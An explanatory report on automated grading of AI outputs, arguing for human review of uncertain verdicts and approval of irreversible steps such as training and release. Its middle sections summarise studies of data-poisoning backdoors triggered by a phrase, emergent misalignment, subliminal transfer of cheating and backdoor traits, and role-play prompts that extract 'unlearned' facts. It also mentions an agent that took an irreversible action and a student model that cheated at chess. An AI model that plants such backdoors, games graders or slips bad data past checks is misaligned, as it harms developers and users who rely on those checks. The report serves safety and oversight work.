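# When automated AI evaluation should hand decisions to people: uncertainty thresholds and approval of irreversible steps

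## What an automated evaluation pipeline decides, and where a person can be asked

Automated evaluation uses software to judge what an AI model produces. A developer gives the model a batch of problems, and a program or a second AI model marks the answers. Developers use these marks to compare models, and increasingly they also act on them without reading the answers. An answer with a good mark can become a training example for another model, and a high enough total can clear a model for release. Marking errors can therefore affect training and release decisions, so the developer has to decide in advance which marks a person will check, and when.

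### From an output to a step

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a paper on how AI agents can learn which permissions to give their subagents, describes a small pipeline of this sort. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system. The researchers generated 4,413 records of agents attempting office and programming tasks. A language model, GLM-5.2, checked every record against a list of criteria and found at least one error in 1,542 of them, most often wrong or incomplete work. The other 2,871 met all the criteria and became training examples.

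In most evaluation pipelines, a model produces outputs and a grader scores them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of performance, and one task can have several graders. The software then combines the scores for each output and for the whole run, and the result triggers the next step.

The rule for combining scores can matter as much as the grader. A pipeline may require a weighted total to reach a set level, or it may require every grader to pass the output. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict version of the second rule, used to filter machine-written training data. A language model scored each sample on five dimensions, and the developers kept only samples with the top score of 5 on all five. If the second reply in a conversation fell short, they kept the conversation up to the first reply. The simplest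 way to combine results across a whole run is the pass rate, which was 65% in the permissions study. Because a model's outputs vary from one attempt to the next, Anthropic's engineers run each task several times before they rely on such a figure.

The pipeline's last step may be to report a score, to mint training data (turn an output, with its grade or label, into an example on which a model will train), or to release a model to the public. A gate is a check that the pipeline must pass before it takes its next step, and one pass rate can serve as the gate for any of these steps. The damage from a wrong grade differs greatly between them. An author can correct a score in a report, but nobody can recall the copies of a model that others have downloaded.

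### The graders, and why they replaced people

Exact-answer checkers compare an output with a stored reference. They are fast, cheap to run and consistent, but like other fixed checks, they handle good answers that nobody foresaw badly. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem through a loophole in the booking policy, and the evaluation recorded a failure even though the customer would have been better off.

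Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code and check how it behaves. They suit programming, where many different solutions can be correct. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes using them to filter training data as standard practice. The developer discards every run whose code fails the tests and trains on the rest. But passing proves only that the code does what the tests check. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, a language model examined coding tasks whose tests had already passed an automatic validation and rejected 30.0% of the tasks as too loose.

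An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates an output. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the evaluation can be a score, a label, a ranking or a preference between two outputs. The practitioner's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends a plain pass or fail, arguing that people do not know what to do with a 3 out of 5. Whatever form the evaluation takes, a pipeline needs a yes or no when it acts. To get one, the LLM-jp-4 developers treated every score below 5 as a fail.

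People used to do this work, and developers still check automated judges against human judgment on open-ended outputs. But people are slow and expensive. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of pieces of work. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments and took a median of 1.9 seconds for each. A smaller specialised judge, JEV, cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 and took 0.15 seconds for each.

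At an hour per item, one expert would need about five working years to evaluate 10,000 items. GPT-6 would take a little over five hours, working on one item at a time, and would cost about $120. The work also has to be repeated for every new version of the model and every new set of training data.

How much accuracy a developer gives up by automating grading depends on the task. The automated grader in GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for the experts. The figures look better on more factual criteria. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, uses criteria such as computed values and required fields, and its grader disagreed with the majority of human raters on 3.8% of them. This error rate is per criterion, so if a piece of work had to meet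 ten such criteria and the errors were independent, about a third of all pieces would receive at least one wrong verdict.

### Accept, reject or escalate

Many pipelines make little allowance for these errors. Most, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as varying the prompt and pooling the answers. Such a pipeline can only accept or reject an item.

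A pipeline can also escalate an item to a human reviewer instead of acting on the grader's verdict. It usually does this when uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. Li and colleagues tested the same routing with a stronger judge instead of a person. Their pipeline accepted JEV's verdict when JEV gave it a high probability and otherwise asked GPT-6. It sent 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers to GPT-6, and it was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone while costing 41% as much. A cruder method is to let the judge reply "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Anthropic recommends this to guard against invented verdicts, and a pipeline can treat the reply as a request for a person.

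A person can also review a whole run or a batch of data, which is the only way to find some faults. When Claude Opus 4.5 first took CORE-Bench, a benchmark of research tasks, it scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce certain tasks exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%. Escalating uncertain items would not have exposed the number-matching fault, because a program that compares digits doesn't measure its own uncertainty. Anthropic's rule is to distrust a score until someone has looked into the details and read some of the transcripts.

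A person can check a run by reading a sample of it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* advises having a domain expert grade a representative sample and comparing the judge's grades with the expert's. The permissions study used a weaker check, in which a second model, GPT-6 Sol, rejudged 100 randomly chosen records and agreed with the first model on 91% of them. This shows that the verdicts depended little on which of the two models was the judge, but it doesn't show how often both were wrong about the same record.

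### Doubt and permanence

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements for when a system involves a person. Under prior approval, the system stops before every consequential action and waits for permission. Under subsequent review, it acts and then shows a person the result. With an escalation trigger, it runs alone until some signal, such as low confidence, makes it stop and ask. Prior approval delays every consequential action, including the correct ones. Subsequent review avoids this delay, but it helps only where someone can still correct the mistake.

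One company can use several forms of human oversight at once. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent that handles internal IT requests at the software firm Dayos. The agent resolves about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve before anything runs. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

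Behind these arrangements lie two separate reasons to ask a person: the verdict may be doubtful, or the step may be permanent. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need to contact people, gives each its own trigger. One fires when the agent's confidence in its next action falls below a set level. The other fires when the action has irreversible side effects, such as deleting a database, whatever the confidence. Applied to evaluation, the two reasons give four combinations:

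| | The developer can easily undo the step | The developer cannot undo the step |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader is sure** | A checker matches a sum to the reference answer, and the score goes to an internal dashboard. Nobody needs to look. | Every test passes, and the developer is about to publish the model for anyone to download. A person approves the release. |
| **The grader is unsure** | A judge gives near-even odds that a summary is faithful, and the score goes to the same dashboard. A person settles the verdict if the item is worth the time. | A judge gives near-even odds that an answer reveals private data, and the answer is about to enter a public dataset. A person settles the verdict, and a person approves publication. |

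When an evaluation is uncertain, the reviewer must be able to tell whether the answer is good, whereas an irreversible step needs someone with the authority to decide whether it should happen at all. That person may never read any of the answers.

Low confidence should not be the only reason to ask a person, because graders are sometimes confident when they are wrong. Li and colleagues found that when GPT-6 chose the worse of two answers, it stated at least 90% confidence in 25% to 41% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A rule based only on confidence would let such mistakes lead to irreversible steps without a person's approval. Asking for approval of every step also fails, because people who must approve everything stop paying attention, a danger IMDA calls alert fatigue.

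### A worked example: 10,000 answers

In a hypothetical case, a model has written 10,000 candidate answers for a training set, 7,000 of them good and 3,000 bad. An automated grader judges 90% of each group correctly.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 6,300 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Bad answers | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

The grader passes 300 bad answers (false accepts) and fails 700 good ones (false rejects). If the pipeline uses every answer that passes as training data, 300 of its 6,600 new examples, or about 4.5%, are bad. The developer loses 700 usable examples to false rejects, but they add nothing harmful to the training set.

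The grader reports a pass rate of 66%, only four points below the true share of good answers, 70%. The gap is small because false accepts and false rejects partly cancel, but 1,000 individual verdicts are wrong. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* warns that raw agreement with human labels can also mislead when one class outnumbers the other. A grader that passed every answer would agree with people on 70% of these items while accepting all 3,000 bad ones.

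Coverage, the share of items the pipeline decides without a person, is 100% here. If the pipeline escalated 2,000 answers, coverage would fall to 80%, and the benefit would depend on which 2,000 it chose. A random 2,000 would contain about 200 of the 1,000 wrong verdicts, and the error rate among the remaining 8,000 would still be 10%. With a perfect measure of uncertainty, the escalated answers would include all 1,000.

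In practice, the developer sees only the bottom row of the table, which shows 6,600 passes and 3,400 fails. The other rows require human labels, and the items that people label to choose the threshold form the calibration set. A random 500 of the 10,000 answers would include about 150 bad ones. The grader would pass about 15 of those, and the developer's estimate of the false accepts would be based only on those cases.

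## Sorting the pipeline's steps by how far they can be undone

To decide which grades a person must check, a developer can start by listing everything a grade can set off. The developer follows one grade through the software, noting which files record it, which programs read it, and what those programs start in turn. In the example of the 10,000 answers, the software writes each passing answer to a training file. A scheduled job may train a model on that file overnight, and the new model may then label next week's data. If there is no gate between these steps, the first is as hard to undo as the last.

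A step is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take far more effort than checking first. To rate a step, the developer asks how much effort and time undoing it would take, who else would have copied or relied on the result by then, and whether anyone would notice the harm. The last question matters because even a perfect backup is useless if the developer never learns that something went wrong.

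Undoing a step usually includes finding the errors. At three minutes each, a person could read the 6,600 accepted answers in 330 hours and remove the 300 bad ones before training. After training, the reading takes just as long, and the developer must also repeat the training and correct whatever people or programs did with the trained model.

### Five criteria and a rule

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a rule for sorting such steps. The paper is about software security, where language models now write code, defend it and attack it, but the criteria fit any action that a machine might take without asking. They are:

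- consequence: how bad a mistake would be
- reversibility: whether, and how fast, someone can undo the action
- time-criticality: whether the decision can wait for a competent reviewer
- verifiability: whether a check exists that is independent of the acting model
- adversarial exposure: whether an attacker could shape the inputs, or the action touches training data, model weights or the checks themselves

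Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight, because it turns an error into a cost. Together the criteria set the most autonomy that a machine may have:

| Highest level allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy: people learn of the action afterwards, if at all | Easy to undo, low consequence, independently verifiable and little exposed to attackers |
| Bounded autonomy: the machine acts within limits that a person set in advance, and people audit a sample | Too urgent for human review, and either easy to undo or independently verifiable; or the action meets all but one of the conditions for full autonomy |
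| Approval of each action | High consequence or hard to undo, with enough time for an informed review |
| Advice only | Hard to verify, and either high in consequence or exposed to attackers |
| Always a human decision | Changing the specification or the limits, accepting remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model in use, switching off a control, signing off an incident |

A program that checks a model's sums against reference answers and posts the score to an internal dashboard meets every condition for full autonomy. If the developer replaces it with an LLM judge from the same family as the model being tested, the step may fail the verifiability condition, because the two models can share blind spots.

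Ghanem measures this by dividing the share of all outputs that are bad and slip past the checker by the share that would slip past if the checker missed this model's bad outputs as often as it misses those from other sources. In the running example, 30% of the answers are bad. If the grader misses 10% of bad answers from other sources, the expected share is 30% × 10%, or 3% of all answers, which is 300. If 600 slipped through, the ratio would be 2, meaning the grader misses this model's mistakes twice as often as those from other sources. A learned judge counts as an independent check only if its ratio is acceptably close to 1.

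Training a model on the accepted answers falls in the last row if people or other programs will use the model, however good the grades are. Ghanem's closest example is updating an attack-detection model on newly collected data. There, the system's owner signs off the update, an independent party evaluates the model on data held back from training, and planted test cases help reveal poisoning. Training an experimental model that nobody uses does not fall in the last row, and a developer can permit such runs in advance.

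The rule works less well for publishing a test question. Nobody can take the question back, but if the consequence is low, the content easy to verify and the exposure small, publication meets all but one of the conditions for full autonomy. The rule would then allow bounded autonomy, even though Ghanem defines that level as covering reversible actions. A safer reading would require a person's approval for every step that nobody can undo. The criteria also omit whether anyone would notice the harm. Ghanem presents the framework's main claims as hypotheses for others to test, and leaves the cut-offs between "high" and "low" to whoever is accountable for the system.

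Preparation can make a step easier to undo. Ghanem describes an incident on a coding platform in which an AI agent took an action it could not reverse, but the platform recovered using a snapshot it had kept. The company then separated development data from live data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Where training data passes the point of no return

A developer can delete an accepted answer from a training file in seconds if no training run has used it yet. During training, each example slightly changes many of the model's weights, the values that determine its behaviour, and later examples build on those changes. The finished model therefore has no separate part holding the answer that the developer could delete. To remove it completely, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the run reached the answer,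 and train again without it.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that a developer can exactly undo a model's training on particular examples. During the original run, the developer records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate for every small batch. To delete data, the developer loads an earlier checkpoint and replays the training from the record, replacing the deleted examples with blank ones of zero weight. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, with a random 5% of the examples removed, the replay matched a separate reference run in all 2,775,208,960 values.

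The method works only if the developer recorded the run from the start and saved a checkpoint before training on the data. It also saves little work when the bad examples are scattered. If the 6,600 accepted answers are in random order, the first of the 300 bad ones appears at about the 22nd example on average, so the developer has to replay more than 99% of the run.

Repeating a run over 6,600 examples still takes little compute compared with training a large model from scratch, and a developer who has kept the new model in-house can return to the previous version. Reversal becomes harder once the new model is in use. Another team may copy its weights, a smaller model may be trained on its outputs (distillation), or it may grade the next batch of data. The developer then has to find and repair each of these separately. If the developer keeps no record of what was derived from the model,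 the step becomes irreversible as soon as someone uses the model's outputs.

### How little bad data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words), to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. With 250 documents the attack worked at every model size, and with 100 it failed. For the largest model, the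 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones. A low percentage of bad data therefore gives little assurance of safety if an attacker can get examples past the grader.

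The running example's 300 false accepts are not directly comparable to the experiment's 250 documents, because an attacker's documents all teach the same response to the same trigger, whereas ordinary mistakes vary in what they teach. The numbers become more comparable if the grader consistently accepts the same kind of error. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that models get before release.

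Bad data can also damage a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the data, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets that produce the effect. For twelve of these datasets, they also trained control models on good answers to the same prompts, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. This suggests that the bad answers cause the misalignment, rather than the prompts or the fine-tuning itself.

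*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects made them misaligned on unrelated questions. The same happened to a reasoning model when an automated grader rewarded it for inaccurate answers. In datasets of 6,000 examples, 25% subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while 75% was needed for code. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's performance and safety fell sharply when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect.

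The running example's 4.5% is below all these figures, but standard tests can miss the effect of smaller doses. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which made the prompts resemble the training code. Under this instruction, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned when the mixture contained 20% insecure code, and some were misaligned even at 5%.

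More training can repair most of this damage. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned through insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 benign examples, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. A developer who runs only the usual test will miss this small remainder.

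### Traits that pass through filtered data

Filtering a bad model's outputs before another model trains on them may not contain the damage, as experiments on subliminal learning show. In these experiments, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats.

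In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried the method on more worrying traits. They steered a teacher model to cheat in a computer chess environment, then trained students on number sequences it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A backdoor was also partly passed on. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Its student did so on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with male names.

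In the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. In another experiment, closer to an ordinary pipeline, a teacher that had learned to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated questions, and a student then trained on the plain text of those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%.

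Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without any. The original model named wolves in 8.9%.

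Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Their models were small, many with only 160 million parameters. The effect was much weaker between less similar models. Among the students that exceeded every control, the median rise in the probability of the target animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, but 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

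Developers often train a model on outputs from its own earlier versions, and transfer is strongest in that case. If such a developer finds that a model learned from bad data, checking that model's outputs for bad content is not enough to clear them for training.

### What unlearning can repair

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining the model from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define success as matching a model trained on the same dataset without the data to be forgotten. The unlearned model must match it within a stated tolerance, either in its weights or in its behaviour.

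Yoon and colleagues argue that most methods called "unlearning" pursue other goals, such as making certain outputs less likely or training the model to refuse. These methods can keep a model from repeating a private address, but they leave intact whatever else it learned from the data. In their example, a model trained on unauthorised mathematical solutions may fail on the original questions after treatment but still solve other problems with the skill it gained from them. Bad training answers raise the same difficulty, because the developer wants to remove a habit that may show up anywhere.

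Suppression is also easy to get around. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a small Llama model facts about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget the facts about two of them. Several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on the standard measure of forgetting. A second model then rewrote the questions as role play, hypothetical cases and false system instructions. The forgotten facts leaked in 72.8% to 84.3% of these attempts, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. The exact rates are uncertain because an automated judge decided what counted as a leak, and a human check agreed with it in only seven of ten cases. But by the same measure, the models leaked almost as often after unlearning as before. For now, developers who must be sure they have removed the influence of some data have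 to retrain the model.

### Steps that leave the developer's hands

Developers publish test questions so that others can check their results. Programs that collect training text from the web may then copy the questions and answers, and later models may do well because they have seen them. Deleting the page does not delete the copies, so the only remedy is to write new questions. The harm is also hard to notice, because the higher scores look like progress.

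Flaws in a test can greatly inflate scores. Ghanem cites a study in which a code model scored 68% on a widely used vulnerability-detection test, and about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled samples. A developer can keep part of a test private, or add a unique string to every published copy so that others can filter the test out of their training data, though this works only if they look for the string. An evaluation pipeline can also leak a test without publishing anything, by turning accepted answers to test questions into training data for the next model.

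Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them, and the developer can publish a corrected version later but cannot make anyone switch to it. Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection, because users can train it further. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a small amount of data, even benign data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Unlearning before release has a similar weakness. According to Yoon and colleagues, a little further training can restore supposedly forgotten information, and so can quantization, a routine compression method.

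The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet. The developer can withdraw the model within minutes and restore the previous version. The model's outputs remain, including code that users have built into their products and text that other developers have collected for training. A gradual launch limits how much of this output accumulates before someone finds a fault. Ghanem recommends releasing software patches the same way, first to a small group of machines, with automatic rollback if something breaks.

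### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 safety policies require people to decide whether to release a model, with test results informing the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who received similar reports.

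The timing of the decision matters as much as who makes it. A company can hold back a model that falls short of its standards in tests before release, but if the same results arrive after an open-weight release, other people already have copies that the company can't recall.

The table below gives a default rule for each step. "Always a person" means one decision about a whole batch or model.

| Step | What undoing it takes | Default rule |
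|---|---|---|
| Post a score to an internal dashboard | Minutes, to correct the entry | Automatic |
| Set aside an answer that the grader failed | Minutes, if the pipeline has kept the answer | Automatic |
| Add a passed answer to a training file that no run can read yet | Seconds, once someone has found the error | Escalate when unsure |
| Publish a score | A correction, which some readers will miss | Escalate when unsure |
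| Train a model for use on the file | A new run from an earlier checkpoint | Always a person |
| Let the trained model write or label more training data | Tracing and redoing everything that descends from it | Always a person |
| Publish test questions | Writing new ones, since nobody can recall the old | Always a person |
| Launch a hosted model | Minutes to withdraw the model, but its outputs remain | Always a person |
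| Release open weights | Impossible | Always a person |

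## Measuring how unsure the automated grader is

To escalate the right items, a pipeline needs a number for each verdict that indicates how likely the verdict is to be wrong. With an LLM judge, the developer can get this number by reading the judge's internal probabilities, asking the judge how sure it is, or collecting several verdicts on the same item and checking whether they agree.

### Calibration and ranking

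A judge's confidence scores are well calibrated if they match its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by its group's size.

A separate measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well the confidence score distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right verdict scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

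Choosing which verdicts to escalate depends mostly on whether the judge's confidence scores rank right verdicts above wrong ones. If all the scores are too high, the developer can raise the threshold to compensate, but no threshold can separate right verdicts from wrong ones with the same scores. The grader in the running example is right on 90% of the answers. If it reported 90% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for choosing which answers to escalate.

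With an AUROC of 0.78, the 2,000 most uncertain of the 10,000 answers would contain about 540 of the 1,000 wrong verdicts, compared with about 200 in a random 2,000. The error rate among the other 8,000 would be about 5.8% instead of 10%. These figures assume that the uncertainty scores of right and wrong verdicts form bell curves of equal width.

### Signals from a single call

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a judge must answer "A" or "B", the developer can read the probabilities of these two tokens just before the judge answers, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the larger as the confidence. This adds nothing to the cost of the call. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this confidence measure on four open-weight judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.80 on three sets of human preferences between pairs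 of answers.

The signal can vanish when the judge writes an analysis before its verdict. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against sources and return its analysis and verdict in a structured format (JSON). On three public benchmarks, at least 99% of the verdict tokens had probabilities above 0.999, probably because the analysis had already settled the answer. The AUROCs were 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. The same model's AUROC was higher on some criteria used internally at Indeed, the researchers' company, ranging from 0.60 for spotting overpromising to 0.995 for grammar. Developers therefore can't assume that a signal that works for one criterion will work for another.

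Many developers cannot access the probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

Any judge can output a confidence rating, in words or as a number, with a few extra tokens. These ratings are often poor. In tests by Badshah and colleagues, they had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, which is chance or slightly worse.

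Hsiao argues that a better prompt makes stated confidence usable on recent models. The prompt warns the judge that it has been overconfident in past evaluations, then asks it to argue for "true", argue for "false" and decide. On nine factual-checking tasks, this reduced the calibration error of all ten models tested, including from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The warning produced most of the reduction, while arguing both sides helped to spread the scores over a wider range. Under the full prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points for the newer models but fell by 1.8 points for the older ones.

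Hsiao measured calibration and agreement with human ratings, which do not directly show whether the judge is less confident when it is wrong. The new prompt is easy enough to try, but the developer still has to test how well its scores separate wrong judgments from correct ones.

A judge's written reasoning is another signal of uncertainty, and using it requires no extra calls. Qi and colleagues use a single prompt that has the judge list the claims, compare each with the source and then give a verdict. A simple program measures how many of the steps support the verdict, how one-sided the findings are, and whether the quotations appear in the source. A regression fitted on human-labelled examples combines these measures with a few surface features, such as the number of hedging words, into one score.

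On the three public benchmarks where token probabilities failed, this score had AUROCs of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91. On three of Indeed's own factual and relevance criteria, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, it flagged 18% to 23% of verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. It failed on overpromising, with an AUROC of 0.46, perhaps because judgments of tone leave fewer checkable steps in the text.

### Asking the same judge again

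A developer can also ask the judge the same question several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and use the share of matching verdicts as the confidence. Badshah and colleagues did this with five calls per pair of answers. Taking the majority verdict made the judges more accurate, but in five of six tests the agreement rate was no better than chance at separating wrong verdicts from right ones. Five calls allow only three levels of agreement (three, four or five votes), and a judge with a consistent bias will repeat the same mistake, which produces high agreement on a wrong verdict.

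*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from testing GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement across repeated calls had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for token probability. But with so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, and none of the three measures was reliable enough to use alone.

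Changing the prompt between calls can expose mistakes that repeating the same prompt would miss. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a method called Simulated Annotators, which changes the examples that the judge sees. The developer collects examples already labeled by several people, typically five from each of five annotators. The judge evaluates the new item once with each annotator's examples, and the developer averages the probabilities. If the five calls give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the verdict is A with an average confidence of 0.7.

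When GPT-4-turbo judged chatbot answers, the method reduced calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723, compared with token probability from a single call. For the much smaller Mistral-7B, AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.632.

It is less clear that the method works by simulating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the human labels in GPT-4-turbo's examples with random ones, the AUROC was still 0.705, so more than three-quarters of the improvement on this dataset came without information about the annotators' preferences. On a second dataset, of summaries, random labels barely improved the ranking, while real labels improved it modestly.

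The extra calls also added little coverage for their cost. In a pipeline that started with cheap judges and moved to GPT-4 when their confidence was low, going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% at the same target for human agreement, while the cost more than quadrupled.

### Swapping the order

A judge that compares two answers often favours whichever is in a particular position, such as first. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% from several stronger MiniMax models. The simplest remedy is to ask in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a sign of doubt. This gives only two levels of confidence, so it can't distinguish a narrow preference from a strong one if neither changes when the order is reversed.

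Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE), introduced by Badshah and colleagues, uses the probabilities instead. Let p₁ be the probability that answer A is better when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that A is better when it comes second. BPE averages the two and takes the binary entropy of the average, a measure of how close a two-way choice is to even:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

U = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

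The uncertainty U is 0 when the judge is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, at even odds.

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.65 when it comes second. The average is 0.80, and the uncertainty is −(0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.20 ln 0.20) = 0.179 + 0.322, or about 0.50. If the judge had given 0.95 both times, the uncertainty would be only 0.20. A judge that is biased toward the first answer might give A 0.95 when A comes first and 0.10 when it comes second. The average would be 0.525 and the uncertainty 0.69, almost the maximum, even though the first call alone looked confident.

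The score does not show why the judge is unsure. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.80 give the same score, 0.50, as probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65, but only the second pair reveals a position bias.

The table shows results from Badshah and colleagues for one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, on two sets of human-labelled pairs. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| Signal | Calls per pair | ECE, MT-Bench | AUROC, MT-Bench | ECE, RewardBench | AUROC, RewardBench |
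|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.234 | 0.704 | 0.140 | 0.739 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.114 | 0.450 | 0.090 | 0.502 |
| Agreement over repeated calls | 5 | 0.212 | 0.464 | 0.137 | 0.501 |
| Agreement between the two orders | 2 | 0.204 | 0.679 | 0.113 | 0.704 |
| Simulated Annotators | 5 | 0.182 | 0.600 | 0.130 | 0.627 |
| BPE | 2 | 0.174 | 0.777 | 0.103 | 0.809 |

A developer who compared the signals by ECE alone would choose stated confidence, which has the best calibration in the table but is almost useless for ranking errors.

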